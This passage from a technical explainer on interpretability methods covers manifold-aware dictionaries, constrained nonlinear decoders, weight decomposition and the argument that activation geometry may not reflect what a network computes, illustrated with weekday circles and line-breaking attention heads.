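A group allows any point in its subspace, although a network may use only a thin curve within it. A manifold-aware dictionary stores the curve itself:

y = Σᵢ rᵢγᵢ(tᵢ) + e,

where γᵢ is the curve for concept i, tᵢ is the position on it and rᵢ is the intensity. The character count then needs two numbers in place of ten strengths.

A unique curve can still be labeled in different ways. For example, a count could equally be recorded as a percentage of 150. Fixing the speed along the curve removes most of this freedom. The estimated position on the curve is also more sensitive to noise when the intensity is low. On a circle of radius 1, noise of 0.05 shifts the angle by at most 3 degrees at an intensity of 1, but can shift it by 30 degrees at an intensity of 0.1. Where a curve bends back close to itself, a small error can also make the estimate jump to a distant value.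 Fitting positions and intensities together is no longer a convex problem, so the answer can depend on the starting point.

The larger risk is that the analyst fits a curve the model does not use. Gupta and colleagues made their weekday ring by fitting a spline through seven averages, and the model does not appear to use most of it. A manifold-aware dictionary would report a position two thirds of the way from Monday to Tuesday as readily as a position the model does use. An analyst can guard against this by checking whether natural inputs produce activations at the intermediate points and whether moving activations through those points changes the output gradually.

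### Nonlinear decoders

A neural network can replace the sum Dz as the decoder, but without restrictions it can reconstruct activations from a meaningless code. Suppose the activations fill a square with sides of length 1. An encoder could record each activation as one number, its position along a zigzag of 100 parallel lines spaced 0.01 apart, and the decoder could convert that number back into a point on the zigzag. The reconstruction error would be about 0.005 at most, and the code would be extremely sparse. But the single number would combine two independent concepts. The code would also be extremely unstable, because an arbitrarily small change in an activation can move it closer to a neighboring line and change its position along the zigzag by almost 2.

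One safeguard is to limit each code entry to the range from 0 to 1 and add noise to it during training. On the zigzag, noise of 0.01 moves the position by a whole line, so the decoder gains nothing by using the zigzag. Another safeguard is to limit how sharply the decoder may bend. A third is to give each concept its own small nonlinear decoder and add their outputs, which keeps additivity, the best-supported part of the linear model. These restrictions improve stability, but they do not guarantee the right concepts. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that statistical independence alone cannot identify the components of a general nonlinear mixture. A unique solution requires further assumptions, such as sparsity, additivity or labelled changes to the input.

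A well-chosen restriction can work well, as it did for onion representations. Csordás and colleagues built a decoder that adds up token vectors at learned scales and an encoder that removes one layer after another. The encoder recovered the tokens with about 98% accuracy. It works because the researchers had already guessed the structure from the network's gates. Nothing in a general-purpose nonlinear autoencoder would have favored that structure.

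### Decomposing the weights

Weight decomposition starts from the computation instead of the activations. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and looks for components that are simple and of which each input needs only a few. A component is unnecessary for an input if removing it hardly changes the output. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced such a method in January 2025 in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, and it recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with superposition. The method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. A successor from later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, uses components of rank one and learns how much each input depends on each of them, which made it more robust and easier to scale.

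The sum alone is not unique. A layer that copies two numbers has the identity matrix as its weights, and

I = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ,

where e₁ and e₂ are the axes and f₁ and f₂ are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. If each input contains only one of the two numbers, the first version needs one component per input and the second needs two. Sparsity settles the matter, as it did for "cat" and "car" in the opening example about dictionaries.

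Stability improves in one respect, because the analyst knows the weights exactly and can require the components to add up to them, leaving no residual in the weights. But which components count as necessary for an input still depends on the inputs tested, the tolerance for changes in the output and the outcome of training. Curves also remain hard to decompose. The attention head that rotates the character counts acts on a whole plane, and a rotation of a plane has rank two. Rank-one components must split it along two arbitrary axes, so the analyst then has to regroup them.

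### Structure that the network does not use

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that all methods based on activations alone may find patterns that describe the activations well but play no part in the model's computation, because activations reflect the data as well as the network. Suppose two sparse properties of the input appear in an activation as (a, b), and the next layer depends only on a + b. Sparse coding will correctly separate a from b, but the only concept the network uses is their sum, which is visible in the next layer's weights and not in the activations.

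Several of the cases above fit this objection. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but correctly answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about what guessing would achieve. Word co-occurrence produces hierarchical geometry even in simple word vectors. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama has circles for cyclic concepts but calculates with ordinary base-10 addition. This is compatible with the results of the interventions by Engels and colleagues, since a model could read the starting day from the circle and do the arithmetic elsewhere.

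The objection is decisive against inferring a mechanism from geometry alone, but weaker against using activations to find candidates and then testing them. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with only probes and interventions, and failed partly because they did not know that the model represents line width and character count as separate quantities. The sparse dictionary pointed them to both, and they could then trace how particular attention heads build and rotate the curves, and predict new failures from the mechanism. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the model's line-break prediction.
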